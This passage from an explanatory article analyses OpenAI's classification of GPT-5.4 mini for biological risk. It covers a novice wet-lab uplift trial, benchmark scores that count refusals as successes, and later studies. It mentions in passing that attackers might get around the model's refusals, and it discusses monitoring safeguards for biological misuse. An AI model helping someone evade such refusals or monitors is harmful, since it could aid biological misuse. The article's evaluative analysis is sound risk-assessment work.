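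The trial's main outcome, which the researchers chose before it began, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

The AI group did somewhat better on individual tasks, with a higher success rate on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). That difference was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session, although testing several tasks makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked.

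The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some laboratory skills are probably easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI helped found, was one of the trial's funders. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust an analysis to suit a funder.

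### What the estimate of 1.42 allows

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

Suppose that 10% of beginners could complete a certain task with the internet alone. The table shows how many would complete it with AI.

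| Point in the range | Effect of AI | Success rate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.74 times | 7.4% |
| Estimate | 1.42 times | 14.2% |
| Upper end | 2.62 times | 26.2% |

AI may therefore have slightly lowered beginners' success rate, left it unchanged or more than doubled it. Under the model, the probability that AI helped was 85.5%. A fivefold increase is very unlikely.

That last point supports OpenAI's judgment. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The effect in this trial was almost certainly well below fivefold. But the forecasters' figure is an opinion, and the interval applies to the average beginner, not an unusually capable one.

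### The automated tests

OpenAI's four tests consist of questions about laboratory work. In two of them, the model has to find errors in laboratory methods. One of these uses published methods, and the other uses unpublished methods that scientists wrote down from their own experience. The last column of the table counts mini's refusals as successes.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Mini | Mini, with refusals |
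|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 41.91% | 50.37% | 46.5% | 47.0% |
| Errors in published methods | 36.73% | 42.48% | 33.64% | 34.24% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 74.33% | 65.00% | 71.67% | 77.77% |
| Errors in unpublished methods | 32.75% | 35.75% | 31.91% | 33.11% |

Counting only correct answers, mini scored below GPT-5 on three of the four tests, though some of the differences are tiny. Mini got about three fewer questions right out of 108 on the test with published methods, and about one fewer out of 156 on the test with unpublished methods.

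The virology test is the exception. Mini scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-5, slightly more than halfway to the score of GPT-5.4, a model that OpenAI treats as High. All three models scored about twice the median expert's 22.1%.

### Counting refusals as successes

The comparison was not quite fair, because OpenAI had tested GPT-5 largely without safety restrictions and mini after full safety training. Mini refused some questions that it might have been able to answer, and an attacker might find a way around the refusals. OpenAI therefore calculated a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a success, and by that measure mini outperformed GPT-5 on three of the four tests.

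Counting refusals as successes changed GPT-5.4's ranking on the test of practical knowledge. It scored 65.0% without them, lower than both of the other models, and 83.8% with them, higher than both.

The second set of scores probably overstates mini's ability, since mini would not have answered every refused question correctly. The framework calls for the more direct method of testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. With such a version of mini, OpenAI would not have needed to guess how well mini would have answered the refused questions.

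OpenAI kept its decision because automated scores are only indirect evidence of whether a model can help someone in a laboratory, and its framework requires a judgement based on all the evidence. The trial was more direct evidence, and OpenAI thought it outweighed small differences in scores. Even with refusals counted as successes, mini's largest lead over GPT-5 was 5.1 points.

Another result supports OpenAI's decision. On the test with unpublished methods, OpenAI's warning level is 36.4%, a score that only the best fifth of experts exceeded. Mini stayed below that level whether or not refusals counted as successes. GPT-5.4 exceeded it only when refusals counted as successes, scoring 38.85%.

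### Too few people finished

The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, which made the trial much less able to detect a difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

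The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI had no effect. OpenAI discussed several limitations of the trial in its appendix on mini, but not this one.

The trial's results limit how many extra people AI could have helped. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher, well short of the increase of more than 21 points that the researchers had planned for. AI clearly did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it could have enabled a few more in every hundred to finish, which could matter with a risk this severe.

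### GPT-5 arrived late

Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, for the last 12 of the 39 sessions. They could also use other companies' models, so the trial cannot show how much GPT-5 itself helped.

OpenAI replied that the trial had tested the full range of leading models available to a novice at the time. It argued that if access to all of them did not significantly improve the main outcome, GPT-5 alone was unlikely to give a novice meaningful help. This argument is reasonable for the models that participants had from the start, but less convincing for a model that arrived after some participants had already fallen too far behind to finish.

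The system card for GPT-5 contains better support for OpenAI's position. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5 before its release, and OpenAI reported that the model's biology abilities were similar to those of the older o3. Participants could use o3 throughout the trial, so having GPT-5 from the first day would probably not have changed the result much.

### Participants and real attackers

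The participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. A real attacker might be more determined and could take longer than eight weeks. Participants also did not use all of the models' features. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain what went wrong.

OpenAI acknowledged both problems but replied that the participants had received training in using AI, had access to the models for weeks and used them heavily. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for such an analysis.

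This answers the objection that participants used AI too little, but not the objection that the trial was too short. The AI group was ahead at nearly every intermediate stage when the trial ended, and some of its members might have finished with more time.

OpenAI also said that novices might do better under "more optimized conditions", but argued that this was not the relevant standard. This is its weakest reply, because its own framework calls for tests that approximate what an attacker could get out of a model, and for treating the results as a lower bound. Hong and colleagues also warned against using their results to estimate "worst-case frontier risk".

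The participants may also have been less experienced than novices as OpenAI defines them. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared more and less experienced participants, but they could check only one task and few participants had much experience.

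### From GPT-5 to a newer model

Even if OpenAI is right about GPT-5, it still has to show that the result applies to mini. It relied on automated tests to show this, although the trial had found that a model can score highly on such tests without being much help in a laboratory.

The argument can still work, because two models with similar scores may be about equally helpful even if both are less helpful than their scores suggest. But the tests would have to cover the abilities that matter, and all four consist of questions. Mini improved most over GPT-5 mini in other kinds of work, such as operating a computer.

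A model that is better at using tools might look up a fact or run analysis software where an older one would have guessed, which could prevent some of the mistakes that held participants back in 2025. Hong and colleagues cautioned that their results might not apply once people connect AI models to additional tools.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-5 included computer-based biology tasks that the model had to carry out itself. OpenAI's appendix has no such results for mini, and they would be the most useful addition to its case. On the other hand, mini tends to guess when it doesn't know an answer, which would make it a poor guide for a beginner who can't recognise a mistake.

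OpenAI applied a stricter standard to cybersecurity than to biology. To assess mini's biological risk, it asked whether there was evidence that the model was "sufficiently more concerning" than GPT-5, and found too little. In cybersecurity, it had treated GPT-5.4 as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. OpenAI would have found it harder to place mini below High in biology by that standard, because few people finished the trial and none of them used mini.

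### Help for experts

The threshold for High covers only help for novices. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it named a second danger, that a model might help experts create or modify a biological threat, and put safeguards in place against this before launch. The trial has little bearing on that danger, which OpenAI did not discuss in its argument about mini.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made a standard laboratory method 79 times as efficient. The research had nothing to do with weapons, but it shows that a model can contribute to advanced laboratory work even if it is of little use to beginners.

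### Responses and later studies

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, discussed its implications in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The result surprised most specialists and forecasters, several of whom lowered their estimates of the current risk. Righetti agreed that the risk was lower than many had inferred from automated tests, but warned that trials like this might underestimate what people could do with AI in the real world. If so, they could not be the only basis for judging the risk.

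Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposed new trials about every six months, with automated tests in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, so Righetti thought a shortage of people able to run such studies was a bigger obstacle than money.

A second trial, also from February 2026, had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners answered biology questions and did programming tasks on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, which seems to be an odds ratio, since accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. AI made no clear difference on one test that required long written answers.

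The two trials are compatible because AI seems to help beginners much more with knowledge and analysis than with physical work, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also concludes. The main protection against misuse of mini may therefore be the difficulty of laboratory work, more than any lack of knowledge in the model.

A more recent study adds little evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, describes a trial in which beginners had five hours to write a laboratory plan with help from one of two models. Reflection concluded that neither model helped them materially. But there were few participants, one of them had a very unusual result, and no group worked without AI. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

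### What the lower classification changes

When OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, it added a two-stage monitoring system for biology, like the one it later used for cybersecurity with GPT-5.4. OpenAI applied this system to all use of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

The framework does not require such a monitoring system for GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI reported that the model had received its full safety training, including on biological risk, but did not say in the appendix whether the monitoring also covered it. The lower classification made little practical difference if mini was monitored, but if it was not, an attacker who got around its refusals would have faced one less barrier than with the older model.

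Extra safeguards sometimes block students and scientists with legitimate questions. Righetti still recommended that AI companies build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly because experience with real users can reduce these mistakes.
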